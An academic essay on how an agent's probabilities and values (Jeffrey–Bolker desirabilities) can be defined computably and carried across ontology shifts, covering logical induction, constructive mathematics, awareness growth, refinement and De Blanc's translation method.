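No computable theory that extends Peano arithmetic is both consistent and complete. Suppose one were, and write a program d that checks whether the theory contains the sentence "d outputs 0". (Programs can refer to their own code, so we can write d.) If the theory contains the sentence, d outputs 1, and Peano arithmetic proves that it does, which contradicts the theory. If the theory doesn't contain the sentence, d outputs 0, and Peano arithmetic proves that too, but the theory is complete, so it contains the sentence's negation. The theory is therefore inconsistent in both cases. A computable coherent probability over the sentences of Peano arithmetic would let us compute such a theory, so no such probability exists.

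This result doesn't depend on worlds. The program d can compute the probability of "d outputs 0" to within 0.1, then output 1 if the result is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If d outputs 1, coherence requires that probability to be 0, and if d outputs 0, coherence requires it to be 1. Either way, the computed result is wrong by at least 0.5. An agent therefore can't avoid the problem by assigning numbers only to propositions. Desirabilities are also undefined for the impossible proposition, and no program can determine in general which sentences of arithmetic are impossible.

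We can come close to a computable probability by listing the sentences and accepting each one that is consistent with the axioms and the sentences accepted so far. A program can approximate this by assuming that a set of sentences is consistent until it finds a contradiction, then revising its earlier decisions. Its verdict on each sentence eventually stops changing, but there is no general way to tell when. Mercier and colleagues take a weighted mixture of several complete theories built this way, which gives a coherent probability that changes with evidence. They still consider it useless for finite beings, who gain nothing from a probability that is only close to computable.

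Probabilities that exclude spurious worlds can't be computed. A complete theory can describe a spurious world, in which some number has a property but 0, 1, 2 and so on all lack it. We can exclude such worlds by requiring the probability of "some number has the property" to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. But Peano arithmetic settles whether each particular number has a simple, checkable property, so these probabilities are all 0 or 1, and their limit is 1 if some number has the property and 0 if none does. Repeating the argument for more complex sentences shows that every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0. By a theorem of Tarski's, no formula of arithmetic can define such a probability, so even a program that may revise its answers forever can't compute it.

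### Logical induction

A coherent agent must also be implausibly good at mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then the agent has to be as sure of this as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, however little time it has had to calculate. An alternative is to let the agent's probabilities start out incoherent and improve as it reasons.

A program's probabilities can become coherent in the limit and still be useless for a long time before that. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) points out that a program could give a sentence arbitrary probabilities until it finds a proof, and only then switch to 1. If the sentence is about the output of a long calculation, its probability might be uninformative until the program has finished that calculation. The paper therefore also requires the program to notice patterns earlier. For example, if one sentence says that a calculation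 outputs 0 and another says that it outputs 1, their probabilities should add up to at most about 1 before anyone runs the calculation.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a stronger condition. It treats the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, the agent sets prices for these shares, while a slow process proves theorems one after another. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no trader that uses an efficiently computable strategy and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from its prices. For example, if the agent persistently overpriced claims that far-off digits of π are 7s, a trader could keep selling those shares and profit as the digits became known. The price of such a share therefore has to approach 10 cents if the digits are hard to predict.

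Garrabrant and colleagues give a computable algorithm that meets this condition and prove that its probabilities become coherent in the limit. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the algorithm computes each day's probabilities but not their limit. They list its drawbacks: it uses resources inefficiently, it doesn't make decisions, and its guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take to apply.

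Demski would replace the utility function with a quantity whose value the agent estimates in the same way. The agent could then revise its expectations as it reasons, without having a function on worlds. But Demski acknowledges in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that such an agent might procrastinate forever if waiting had a real benefit. It could remain confident that it would press the button later, because no finite number of days without a press contradicts this. Its beliefs would be coherent but would give probability to the spurious world. Demski thinks the people who build such an agent might strongly object to this behaviour and would need a way to correct it. Kosoy is not convinced that logical induction solves the problem, and its guarantees do not seem to rule this behaviour out.

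### Real numbers without excluded middle

Constructive mathematicians accept that something exists only if they have a method for finding it. For them, a real number comes with a method for approximating it to within any margin. But such a method doesn't always let us compare two numbers. Take any program, and let x be 1/2ⁿ if it halts at step n and 0 if it never halts. We can approximate x to within 1/2ᵏ by running the program for k steps. But if we could always determine whether x is zero, we could determine whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible. Constructive mathematicians therefore don't assume that every number is either zero or not zero. That assumption would be an instance of the *law of excluded middle*, the principle that every proposition is either true or false.

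Bolker's ordering axiom requires the agent either to prefer one of two propositions or to be indifferent between them. If A has desirability x and B has desirability 0, there may be no way to find out which is the case. However, the agent can compute the difference to within a third of any positive margin, which is enough to establish either that A is better than B or that any advantage A has over B is smaller than the margin. This is enough for an agent that doesn't mind negligible losses, but Bolker's theorem assumes the exact ordering.

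To calculate a desirability, the agent must also divide v(A) by P(A), which requires a positive lower bound on P(A). Suppose all desirabilities lie between −10 and 10 and the agent knows that P(A) is at least 0.01. It can then calculate V(A) to within 0.1 by computing v(A) and P(A) to within 0.00005. If it knows only that P(A) is at least 0.0001, it needs about a hundred times more precision. If it has no positive lower bound, it doesn't know how much precision is enough.

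Under Bolker's axioms, every possible proposition has positive probability, but a proof that P(A) isn't zero doesn't necessarily provide a positive lower bound. Rute reports that the Russian school of constructive mathematics accepted Markov's principle, which says that if the terms of a sequence of zeros and ones aren't all 0, then one of them is 1. Under this principle, an agent that knows P(A) isn't zero can keep approximating it until it finds a positive lower bound, although it can't predict how long this will take.

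Infinite "or"s raise another problem, because a bounded, increasing sequence of computable numbers may have an uncomputable limit. Brouwer, who developed a constructive measure theory in 1919, therefore counted an open region as measurable only if its measure could be constructed. Kosoy's example involves such a limit, so by Brouwer's standard "ever pressed" would have no probability, although "pressed on a given day" would have one for every day.

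### Valuing a proposition that no one can verify

Suppose an agent's propositions are limited to verifiable ones, which include "ever pressed" but not "never pressed". Negation then works as it did for regular open sets. Vickers gives the general rule in *Locales and Toposes as Spaces*: "not U" is the largest open region that doesn't overlap with U. Every nonempty open region of histories includes one with a press, because no finite run of zeros rules out a later press. Only the empty region avoids overlapping with "ever pressed", so "not ever pressed" is the impossible proposition.

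In Demski's example, "ever pressed" has probability 1/2 and its negation has probability 0. The remaining 1/2 is the probability of the history in which the agent never presses the button, but no verifiable proposition is true only in that history. "Ever pressed or not ever pressed" is the same proposition as "ever pressed", so it also has probability 1/2. The law of excluded middle fails even though every history either contains a press or doesn't.

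The agent therefore has no proposition to which it can attach the value −10, but it can still take the bad outcome into account in two ways. It can subtract "ever pressed", which has v = 1/2 × 10 = 5 and probability 1/2, from its prospects as a whole, which have v = 0 and probability 1. The remainder has v = −5 and probability 1/2, so its average value is −5 / (1/2) = −10. The agent can also evaluate "no press for n days", which it can verify after n days. The desirability of this proposition approaches −10 as n grows.

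We could restore excluded middle by treating every open region U as identical to "not not U". Vickers does this with the real line, and the result is the algebra of regular open sets, which has no points. Doing the same for the button would make "ever pressed" certain, because "not ever pressed" is impossible and its negation is therefore certain. The agent would then have no reason to press the button. To use classical logic and keep the bad outcome possible, we have to add "never pressed" as a new proposition, even though nobody can verify it.

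### Compactness without points

Locale theory can recover much of what ultrafilters were useful for without assuming that they exist. For example, the earlier proof that the Stone space is compact used an ultrafilter that lay outside every region, so it depended on the prime ideal theorem. Proving that the corresponding locale is compact doesn't require that theorem.

An *ideal* is a set of propositions that contains the impossible proposition, the "or" of any two of its members, and everything that implies one of its members. We can read it as the claim that at least one of its members is true. The ideals of a Boolean algebra form a frame, and therefore a locale. The "or" of a collection of ideals is the set of propositions that imply an "or" of finitely many of their members. If the collection covers the whole locale, this set contains the trivial proposition, so the trivial proposition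 implies an "or" of finitely many members. These members come from finitely many ideals, which already cover the locale, so the locale is compact.

We can also extend the agent's probabilities to ideals by giving each ideal the least upper bound of the probabilities of its members. If desirabilities lie between −M and M, the same method extends M · P + v, which is never negative, and we then subtract M times the extended probability to get v. The points of this locale are the ultrafilters, but we need the prime ideal theorem only to prove that there are enough of them to distinguish all the ideals.

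The difference is even clearer for real numbers. According to the Heine–Borel theorem, if open intervals cover the stretch from 0 to 1, including both ends, then finitely many of them already cover it. Vickers notes that constructive mathematicians can prove this for the locale of real numbers but not, in general, for the space of its points. Kreisel and Lacombe's intervals show why. They contain every computable number from 0 to 1, so they cover every point for someone who recognises only computable numbers. But their total length is less than 0.01, so no finite number of them can cover the whole stretch. In the locale, intervals cover a region only if this follows from the rules for combining intervals, and for these intervals it doesn't. The part they leave out has a total length of more than 0.99. In Bolker's algebra, an agent can assign a desirability to the proposition that the number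 lies in that part, even though nobody can compute a number for which it is true.

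## When the new ontology only adds distinctions

In the simplest kind of ontology shift, an agent keeps all its old propositions and gains new ones that divide them more finely. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, call this *refinement*. They describe someone deciding whether to go to a cinema without knowing what is on. She expects a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. Then she realises that the language could be easy or hard, which matters because her French and German are poor. The four possibilities become eight, and her algebra grows from 16 propositions to 256.

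Values on propositions work best when the new ontology only adds distinctions. If "the film is in French" had desirability 10, it is still a proposition in the larger algebra and can keep that desirability. A utility function on the old worlds is strictly speaking undefined, because "French and a thriller" no longer settles everything and so isn't a world. But the 240 new propositions don't have desirabilities yet, and Jeffrey's rule usually allows many different ones.

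### What the old values leave open

Suppose easy French and hard French are equally likely. By Jeffrey's rule, their desirabilities must average 10. They could be 10 and 10, if she doesn't care how hard the language is, or 30 and −10, if she would love an easy film and hate a hard one. Her old desirabilities are the same in both cases.

We can say more if her values have limits. If every desirability lies between −20 and 20, neither half can be worth less than 0, because the other would then have to be worth more than 20. Each half therefore lies between 0 and 20. In general, let V be the desirability of an old proposition, let q be the share of its probability that belongs to a new part, and let all desirabilities lie between −M and M. The desirability of the part then lies between

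(V − (1 − q)M) / q  and  (V + (1 − q)M) / q,

and also between −M and M. With V = 10 and M = 20, a part with 90 per cent of the probability must be worth between 8.9 and 13.3. A part with 25 per cent or less could have any value from −20 to 20. The old values therefore say little about unlikely special cases, however bad those might be.

Preferences about new propositions can also narrow down the probabilities of old ones. In the earlier example of regions A, B and C, with desirabilities 10, 0 and −4, the ranking didn't determine whether the agent considered A or C more probable. Suppose a new distinction splits every part of C into equally probable halves worth 12 and −20. Bolker's transformations must keep the probabilities of these halves positive too, which restricts c to between −0.083 and 0.05. The probability of A is then at most 0.3 and that of C at least 0.4, so the agent must consider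 C more probable than A.

### Carrying utilities over from the old worlds

Someone who starts from worlds can give each new world the utility of the old world it refines. Each new world refines exactly one old world, because it settles all the old propositions as well as the new ones. De Blanc's method of mapping new states back onto old ones does the same thing if it maps each new state to the old state it refines.

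If the old probabilities stay the same, these utilities reproduce all the old desirabilities. So there is always at least one consistent way to extend the agent's values. But this method always gives the answer 10 and 10. It treats the agent as indifferent to every distinction it hadn't yet drawn, so the woman with poor French would be as happy with a film she couldn't follow as with one she could.

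An agent with values only on its old propositions can't yet choose between an easy film and a hard one, while an agent with carried-over utilities can choose, but only by relying on an indifference it may never have had. A defender of worlds could also leave the new utilities open, and would then be in the same position as the Jeffrey–Bolker agent. I think missing numbers are the smaller problem, since it is at least obvious when numbers are missing that something remains to be decided.

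### Whether the old numbers should stay the same

So far the old probabilities and desirabilities have stayed fixed. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule of this kind for probabilities, called *reverse Bayesianism*. When an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones should not change. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) points out that under this rule, if the set of possibilities as a whole stays the same, as in a refinement, the new probability function extends the old one to the larger algebra.

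The philosopher Richard Bradley defended a similar rule in his book *Decision Theory with a Human Face*. He argued that merely discovering that one's attitudes were defined "on a domain that has proved too coarse" gives no reason to change them. In *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, Bradley (2022) bases the rule on a principle of conservatism, under which one should keep an attitude unless what one learns gives a reason to revise it.

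Steele and Stefánsson use the cinema to argue against this rule. Once the woman thinks about the difficulty of the language, it occurs to her that the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would probably choose an easy film. She associates easy language with thrillers, so she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller. Suppose she originally gave thrillers and comedies probability 0.5 each and valued them at 10 and 4, so that going to the cinema was worth 7. If she now gives thrillers probability 0.62, going is worth 7.7, although she values thrillers and comedies exactly as before.

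Bradley replies that becoming aware of a new distinction changed nothing, and that the change came from an inference she then drew from it. *Unforeseen Evidence* similarly allows for ordinary learning alongside a change in awareness. Steele and Stefánsson find the two-step description artificial, because the second step would be a change of mind with no obvious cause. The choice between these descriptions makes little difference to the agent's values. On either one, the value of going to the cinema ends up at 7.7, so an agent that kept its old numbers would be making a mistake.

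Schipper (2025) gives another reason why the ratios might change. An agent that is slightly unsure of its probabilities may have several candidate probability functions and use the one it trusts most. Becoming aware of something new can change which candidate it trusts most. The agent may then appear to violate reverse Bayesianism, even though it applied the rule to every candidate.

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, raises a more fundamental objection with two examples:

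- You are staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there may be a second tenant.
- Someone is about to toss a fair coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead.

At first, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" are equivalent for you, and so are "lion" and "tails". If all the old ratios stay the same, each pair must remain equally probable, and the second tenant and Stonehenge get probability zero. We could avoid this by letting some ratios change, but we would need different changes in the two examples. In the flat, it seems natural to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely and make "a tenant is singing" more probable. With the coin, tails should stay at 0.5 and "lion"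 should become less probable. Yet the old probabilities and the logical relations between the propositions are the same in both examples.

Bradley calls this objection "completely sound". He now thinks we have to decide which new proposition corresponds to each old one before applying the rule. In the coin example, the old proposition "tails" becomes "lion or Stonehenge". In the flat example, the old proposition about the tenant becomes "Bob" alone. This decision also affects desirabilities. If you have bet on the toss and tails was worth 10, then "lion or Stonehenge" is still worth 10 and the value of "lion" is open. If the old proposition became "lion" alone, "lion" would be worth 10 and the value of tails would be open.

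Only the first way of matching propositions makes the old algebra part of the new one. The second doesn't preserve negation, because the old proposition "not heads" becomes "lion", whereas the new "not heads" is "lion or Stonehenge". *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) therefore argues that we need a theory of how an agent revises its set of propositions before we can say how it should extend its beliefs to them. Even in this easy kind of ontology shift, the probabilities and desirabilities don't determine which way to match the propositions, so the choice takes judgement. Bradley acknowledges that he still lacks a good account of how to make it.

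### Expecting to change one's mind

An agent may also expect to become more aware. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, propose that such an agent's current probabilities should equal the probabilities it expects to have later, if all that happens in between is a gain in awareness. They call this principle *Awareness Reflection*.

In their example, you give sunny and cloudy weather probability 0.4 each, and some other kind of weather that you can't specify probability 0.2. You expect that when you are more aware, you will give sunny weather 0.6 and cloudy weather 0.2, or the reverse. If both outcomes are equally likely, your expected probability for each kind of weather is still 0.4, so you satisfy Awareness Reflection. But you are certain to violate reverse Bayesianism, because you will consider one kind three times as likely as the other.

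Steele and Stefánsson support the principle with a betting argument. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that you will later give sunny weather probability 0.5, but on the supposition that you will, you now give it 0.7. You should then consider each of these bets fair:

1. You pay 0.35 and get 1 if it is sunny and your later probability is 0.5.
2. You pay 0.35 and get 0.7 if your later probability is not 0.5.
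3. You pay 0.10 and get 0.2 if your later probability is 0.5.

You pay 0.80 in total. If your later probability is not 0.5, you get back 0.7, so you lose 0.1. If it is 0.5, you get 0.2, and the bookmaker can then pay you 0.5 for your promise to pay 1 if it is sunny. This promise cancels the first bet, so you again lose 0.1.

They propose a similar principle for preferences. If you now prefer the beach to staying at home, you shouldn't predict that greater awareness alone will reverse this preference. Otherwise you would be willing to pay to prevent your better-informed self from choosing. The principle doesn't apply to experiences that might change your fundamental values, such as taking a hallucinogenic drug. This exception makes sense, but it weakens the principle because it can be hard to tell whether a new distinction has clarified someone's values or changed them.

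### The value of refining before acting

In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) apply the same idea to desirabilities in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory. In their main example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange. They can divide it or fight over it, and at first neither option seems better. Then they realise there is more than one way to divide it. The arborist wants the fruit for its seeds and the baker wants the rind for its zest, so both can do better than they expected.

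A refinement replaces an act A with two narrower acts, "A and B₁" and "A and B₂". Before refining, the agent doesn't know what desirabilities u₁ and u₂ or probabilities p₁ and p₂ it will give them, but it has a probability distribution over these numbers. The *refinement reflection principle* requires the current desirability of A to equal its expected desirability after refinement:

U(A) = E[(p₁u₁ + p₂u₂) / (p₁ + p₂)].

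If the agent has propositions about how its reflection will turn out, part of this principle follows from Jeffrey's rule, which requires the value of dividing the orange to be an average of its values given each possible outcome of reflection. The rest of the principle is that the agent should trust its later judgement. For example, given that the arborist will value dividing the orange at 14 after reflection, she should value it at 14 now.

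London and Mohseni prove that refining one of the best available acts before choosing has positive expected value, if refining is free. The larger of the two parts' values, u₁ and u₂, is at least their weighted average, and greater if they differ and both parts have positive probability. By the reflection principle, the expected weighted average is the act's current value, so an agent that can choose the better part can expect to do better than the current value.

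Suppose the arborist values dividing the orange at 10 and fighting at 8. There is a 50 per cent chance that she will find she doesn't care which part of the orange she gets, so both ways of dividing it are worth 10. Otherwise, she will value getting the fruit at 30 and getting the rind at −10. If she considers both ways of dividing it equally likely, the expected value of dividing is still 10, as the principle requires. But the expected value of the best way to divide it is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20, so she expects to gain 10 by thinking first.

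The theorem assumes that the agent gives positive probability to every range of possible values, which would rule out this example and any agent that knows its values lie between −20 and 20. But the proof only needs some chance that the two parts differ in value. An agent that carries over utilities from its old worlds, and is sure that they are right, doesn't meet even this weaker condition. It expects no new distinction to affect value, so it sees no benefit in reflecting on its values.

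A more important assumption is that the agent can choose between the parts. If the baker decides who gets the rind, and the arborist still considers both outcomes equally likely, dividing the orange is worth 10 whether or not she refines it. Refining can still help if it changes her view of the whole act. Suppose she will end up valuing dividing at either 14 or 6, with equal probability. In the second case she can fight instead, which is worth 8, so her expected value is 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 8 = 11. But this is an ordinary benefit of information, and it disappears if no outcome of her reflection would change her choice.

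The result also depends on which quantity the agent maximises. London and Mohseni at one point define an act's expected utility as its desirability multiplied by its probability, and they define the expected gain from refinement using this product. The theorem is about desirabilities alone and would be false for the product. Suppose the arborist gives dividing the orange probability 0.6 and fighting 0.4. The products are 6 for dividing and 3.2 for fighting. If she splits dividing into two equally likely acts that are both worth 10, each has a product of only 3. The highest product falls from 6 to 3.2, and she would now fight, although she still considers fighting worse. Desirability is the right quantity here, because the product can make an option look worse merely because she described it in more detail.

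A smaller problem is that rescaling the probabilities changes their expected values. London and Mohseni allow an act's probability to change during refinement, but require its expected value to stay the same before they rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. If an act with probability 0.5 is equally likely to get 0.2 or 0.8, rescaling changes these to about 0.29 and 0.62, which average 0.45. The agent then violates Awareness Reflection. The theorem still holds because rescaling doesn't affect the relative probabilities of the two parts.

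Refinement can also help an agent that doesn't know how to weigh different values against each other. Suppose that telling a friend about a mistake scores 2 for compassion and 8 for honesty, while saying nothing scores 6 and 3. The agent then realises that it could tell the friend gently, which scores 7 and 9, or bluntly, which scores −3 and 7. Telling the friend gently scores highest on both values, so the agent no longer needs to weigh compassion against honesty. London and Mohseni prove that refinement has a positive probability of resolving a dilemma in this way, as long as the agent's uncertainty includes such outcomes.

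If reflection takes time or effort, the agent should continue only while the expected gain from the next refinement exceeds the value of that time or effort. If successive refinements have expected gains of 5, 3 and 1, and each takes time or effort worth 2, the agent should refine twice.

### Distinctions that the agent cannot yet state

Awareness Reflection only requires expectations about old propositions, not about distinctions you can't yet describe. For example, you can expect to change your mind about whether it will be sunny without knowing which new kind of weather you will think of. Steele and Stefánsson's weaker version of the principle allows you to have no such expectations, and only forbids ones that conflict with your current probabilities.

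The arborist's situation is harder, because she needs expectations about the new parts themselves. She can't say "the part with the seeds will be worth 30" before she has thought of the seeds. At most, she can expect one part of the orange to be better than the other and have some idea of how much they will differ. That is enough for London and Mohseni's theorem, which doesn't depend on which part is better.

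She can't work out how large this difference will be from her current desirabilities, since 10 and 10 have the same average as 30 and −10. She can work out more if she has already thought of one of the parts. Steele and Stefánsson discuss cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, which might cause severe smog. A policymaker may imagine smog with no other side effects, but suspect that smog could also come with side effects she can't yet describe. Suppose that smog as a whole has desirability −10, smog with no other side effects has −4, and the two cases are equally likely. By Jeffrey's rule, smog with unknown side effects then has desirability −16.

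This method doesn't work if the policymaker suspects that every possibility she can describe will split in some way she hasn't thought of, because she then has no fully described case to compare with the others. Steele and Stefánsson think she can still use past experience, such as the fact that major new technologies have often had harmful side effects nobody foresaw. London and Mohseni similarly expect people to gain more from reflecting on unfamiliar problems than on ones they have already thought through. An agent can use this kind of evidence to help decide whether to look for new distinctions, but not to assign values to them in advance.

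## When the new ontology replaces the old concepts

A refinement keeps all the old propositions and only divides them further. In more disruptive ontology shifts, two old propositions can turn out to be the same, a proposition that seemed possible can become contradictory, or an old proposition may have no counterpart in the new ontology.

Suppose an agent believes that the morning star and the evening star are two planets, and it cares whether there is life on them.

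| Old world | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Life on both | 10 | 0.1 |
| Life on the morning star only | 6 | 0.3 |
| Life on the evening star only | 6 | 0.1 |
| Life on neither | 0 | 0.5 |

Life on the morning star has desirability (0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 6) / 0.4 = 7, and life on the evening star has desirability (0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 6) / 0.2 = 8. The agent then learns that the morning star and the evening star are both Venus. If both propositions now mean "there is life on Venus", they must have the same desirability.

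### Exact translation

A translation assigns a new proposition to each old one, and it is *exact* if it preserves "and", "or" and "not". Suppose the agent translates both "there is life on the morning star" and "there is life on the evening star" as "there is life on Venus". If the translation is exact, "there is life on the morning star only" must become "there is life on Venus and there isn't", which is impossible. In general, an exact translation merges two propositions A and B if and only if it makes both "A and not B" and "B and not A" impossible.

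Every exact translation of old propositions into new ones also gives a map from new worlds to old worlds. Each new world corresponds to the old world in which an old proposition is true exactly when its translation is true in the new world. Because the translation preserves "and", "or" and "not", these truth values are consistent and settle every old proposition, so they form an old world. The new world with life on Venus corresponds to the old world with life on both stars, and the new world without life corresponds to the old world with life on neither. No new world corresponds to the other two old worlds, which have life on only one star.

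This map is *continuous*, which for Stone spaces means that for every old proposition A, some new proposition is true in exactly those new worlds that the map sends to worlds where A is true. That new proposition is the translation of A, so every continuous map also gives an exact translation. This one-to-one correspondence between translations and continuous maps is the other half of Stone duality.

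We can check the correspondence by counting. The new algebra has four propositions: the impossible one, the trivial one, "life on Venus" and "no life on Venus". An exact translation can send each of the two old propositions about life to any of these four, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 translations. A map of worlds can send each of the two new worlds to any of the four old ones, which also gives 16.

For Boolean algebras, exact translation is therefore the same problem whether it is stated with worlds or with propositions, so dropping worlds can't solve it. Both approaches also give the same values. An agent that starts from worlds carries the utility 10 over to life on Venus. An agent that starts from desirabilities has to discard the 7 and the 8, because they average over possibilities that the new ontology rules out. If it first conditions on there being life on both stars or on neither, both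 propositions have desirability 10.

But 10 is a doubtful answer. The agent assigned 10 to life on both stars because two inhabited planets are better than one, and Venus is only one planet. We could instead translate "there is life on the morning star" as "there is life on Venus" and "there is life on the evening star" as the impossible proposition. This translation is just as exact, and it gives life on Venus a value of 6. Nothing in the algebras or the spaces of worlds gives us a reason to prefer either answer.

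When the algebras are infinite, an exact translation in the button example could make "first press on day n" impossible for every n and still make "pressed some day" certain. Every new world would then map to the spurious world where the agent presses the button on no day. We can prevent this by requiring translations to preserve infinite "or"s. For algebras without points, such as Bolker's, mathematicians define a continuous map between locales as a translation of this kind in the opposite direction, so the two notations agree by definition.

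The other complication is a reason to define values on worlds. Suppose the agent's old ontology contained only "pressed some day" and its negation, and its new one contains only propositions about finitely many days. Every infinite string of zeros and ones determines whether the agent ever presses the button, so we can map the strings to the old utilities, 10 and −10. But this map isn't continuous, and no new proposition is equivalent to "pressed some day". An agent with values only on propositions therefore has to enlarge its new algebra before it can translate the old one.

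### When a valued proposition becomes impossible

An agent might care only about whether the spirits of its ancestors are at peace, valuing peace at 10 and everything else at 0. If it then adopts an ontology without spirits, the exact translation of "the spirits are at peace" is the impossible proposition. That proposition's desirability, v/P, is 0/0, so the 10 no longer applies to anything, and every possible proposition is worth 0.

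Mapping new worlds to old ones gives the same result. Each new world corresponds to an old one in which the spirits are not at peace, so each has utility 0. The resulting utility function is defined everywhere, unlike the one in de Blanc's temperature example, but it gives the agent no reason to do anything.

Sometimes no exact translation exists. Suppose the old ontology treated it as certain that the spirits are either at peace or restless. These two propositions can't both become impossible, because their disjunction was the trivial proposition and must stay trivial. De Blanc's classical agent has this problem if it holds that every region has some temperature and its new ontology has no counterpart for any temperature.

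The agent can still leave out the propositions without counterparts and translate the rest. Suppose that, in the earlier example, pain has a counterpart but admiration doesn't. The desirabilities of pain (−2) and of its absence (2.5) still obey Jeffrey's rule, so the agent can keep them without further calculation. An agent with utilities on worlds has to average the utilities of worlds that differ only in admiration to get the same numbers.

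However, the −2 depends on how likely the agent thought it was that people in pain are admired, so the agent would be keeping a number based on its beliefs about a concept it has given up.

### De Blanc's method for inexact translation

When no exact translation is satisfactory, an agent can look for an approximate one. De Blanc does this for *finite-state models*, which have finitely many hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation with probabilities that depend on the new state. A table T of transition probabilities for each action and a table S of observation probabilities therefore describe the whole model. The actions and observations stay the same when the agent changes models.

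The method looks for a *stochastic map* φ from new states to old ones, which gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is the expected utility under that distribution. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states, and to be close to a perfect match if the models nearly match. He also uses a stochastic map ψ from old states to new ones.

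With these maps, each model can imitate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, the agent can translate its state into the old model with φ, apply the old transition T₀, and translate the result back with ψ. The result should be close to the new transition T₁. The same should hold with the models exchanged, and each model should also predict the other's observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which for a true distribution p and an approximation q is

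D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) · log(p(i) / q(i)).

It is zero when p and q are equal and infinite when q rules out something that p allows. The method adds up the divergences for all starting states and chooses φ and ψ to minimise

Σ [D(T₁ ‖ ψT₀φ) + D(T₀ ‖ φT₁ψ)] + D(S₁ ‖ S₀φ) + D(S₀ ‖ S₁ψ),

where the sum covers all actions. De Blanc's displayed formula has an extra map in each observation term, which makes the sizes of the tables incompatible. The version here follows his verbal description.

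In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has utility 1. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

De Blanc searched for the best maps by starting from random ones and repeatedly making small improvements. The search sometimes got stuck, but the best of ten runs gave a sensible φ. It sends each new end to the corresponding old end, the new second place to the old second, and the new fourth place to the old third. The new middle place goes to the old second with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. The right end therefore keeps utility 1, and every other place has utility 0.

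This is the intuitive answer, but the example is easy because the agent can see its goal. Only the right end produces the observation "right end", so the observation terms alone are enough to make φ match it with the old right end. The maps are less accurate elsewhere. If the agent steps right from the second place, it reaches the middle, but the translated old model gives this only a 28 per cent chance and predicts that the agent will usually overshoot. De Blanc considers the maps good enough that translating there and back nearly recovers the original information. That is fair for the ends, but translating the middle place there and back returns it with a probability of only 0.276.

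Now suppose the goal was the third of the four places. The method gives the new fourth place utility 1 and the middle place about one half, so the agent heads for the fourth. This is the right choice if the agent valued the old third place for being next to the right end, but if it valued that place for being two steps from the left end, it should go to the middle.

Hidden states can make the problem worse. Suppose two states lead to the same observations, play the same role in the transitions, and differ only in that a distant person is happy in one and miserable in the other. Swapping them changes none of the divergences, so the method could just as well reverse the agent's preference between them. This happens because the method ignores the states' labels, which was one of De Blanc's requirements.

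He calls the method ad hoc and notes that the calculations become intractable for large ontologies. In practice he would have programmers specify utilities in one ontology they understand and translate them into many possible ontologies before they turn the agent on.

### Propositions that are half true

The old proposition "the agent is in the right half of the corridor" is true in the third and fourth of the four places. Under φ, it is false in the first two of the five places, true in the last two, and true to a degree of about one half in the middle. The half doesn't express uncertainty about the agent's position, since the agent may be certain that it is in the middle.

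No proposition in a Boolean algebra is half true in a world. We could assign the middle place to one half of the corridor, which would make the translation exact, but then we would be back to choosing between exact translations. If we accept degrees of truth instead, the degree of an "and" doesn't depend only on the degrees of its parts. In the middle place, "right half" and "not right half" are both true to degree one half. "Right half and right half" is also true to degree one half, but "right half and not right half" is true to degree zero.

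Stochastic maps thus fall outside Stone duality, which matches each new world with a single old one. For a broad class of spaces, *Categories of abstract and noncommutative measurable spaces* (2025) shows that the stochastic maps with only probabilities 0 and 1 are exactly the ordinary maps. *Discrete probabilistic and algebraic dynamics* (2017) describes a wider duality that includes the others. It matches continuous stochastic maps with maps between algebras of functions that preserve sums, positivity and the constant 1. These maps between algebras need not preserve products, which correspond to "and" for functions that take only the values 0 and 1. Inexact translation can therefore also be written with or without worlds, but the agent still has to choose which approximation to use.

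### Quantum propositions

De Blanc's agent originally moved from classical to quantum physics, and in quantum physics there may be no new worlds to map from. Propositions about a simple quantum system correspond to subspaces of a vector space, such as lines and planes through the origin. "A and B" is the overlap of two subspaces, "A or B" is the smallest subspace that contains both, and "not A" is everything perpendicular to A. Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann introduced this *quantum logic* in 1936.

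For a particle of spin 1, the space has three dimensions. A measurement of the spin along any axis gives 1, 0 or −1. Let a, b and c be the propositions that the spin along the z axis is 1, 0 and −1. They correspond to three perpendicular lines. Let d be the proposition that the spin along the y axis is 0, and e that the spin along the x axis is 0. The lines for d and e lie in the plane of a and c, halfway between them, and are perpendicular to each other. "a or c" is therefore the same proposition as "d or e".

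These propositions don't form a Boolean algebra. In a Boolean algebra, "d and (a or c)" is the same as "(d and a) or (d and c)". Here "d and (a or c)" is d, but the line d meets a and c only at the origin, so "(d and a) or (d and c)" is impossible.

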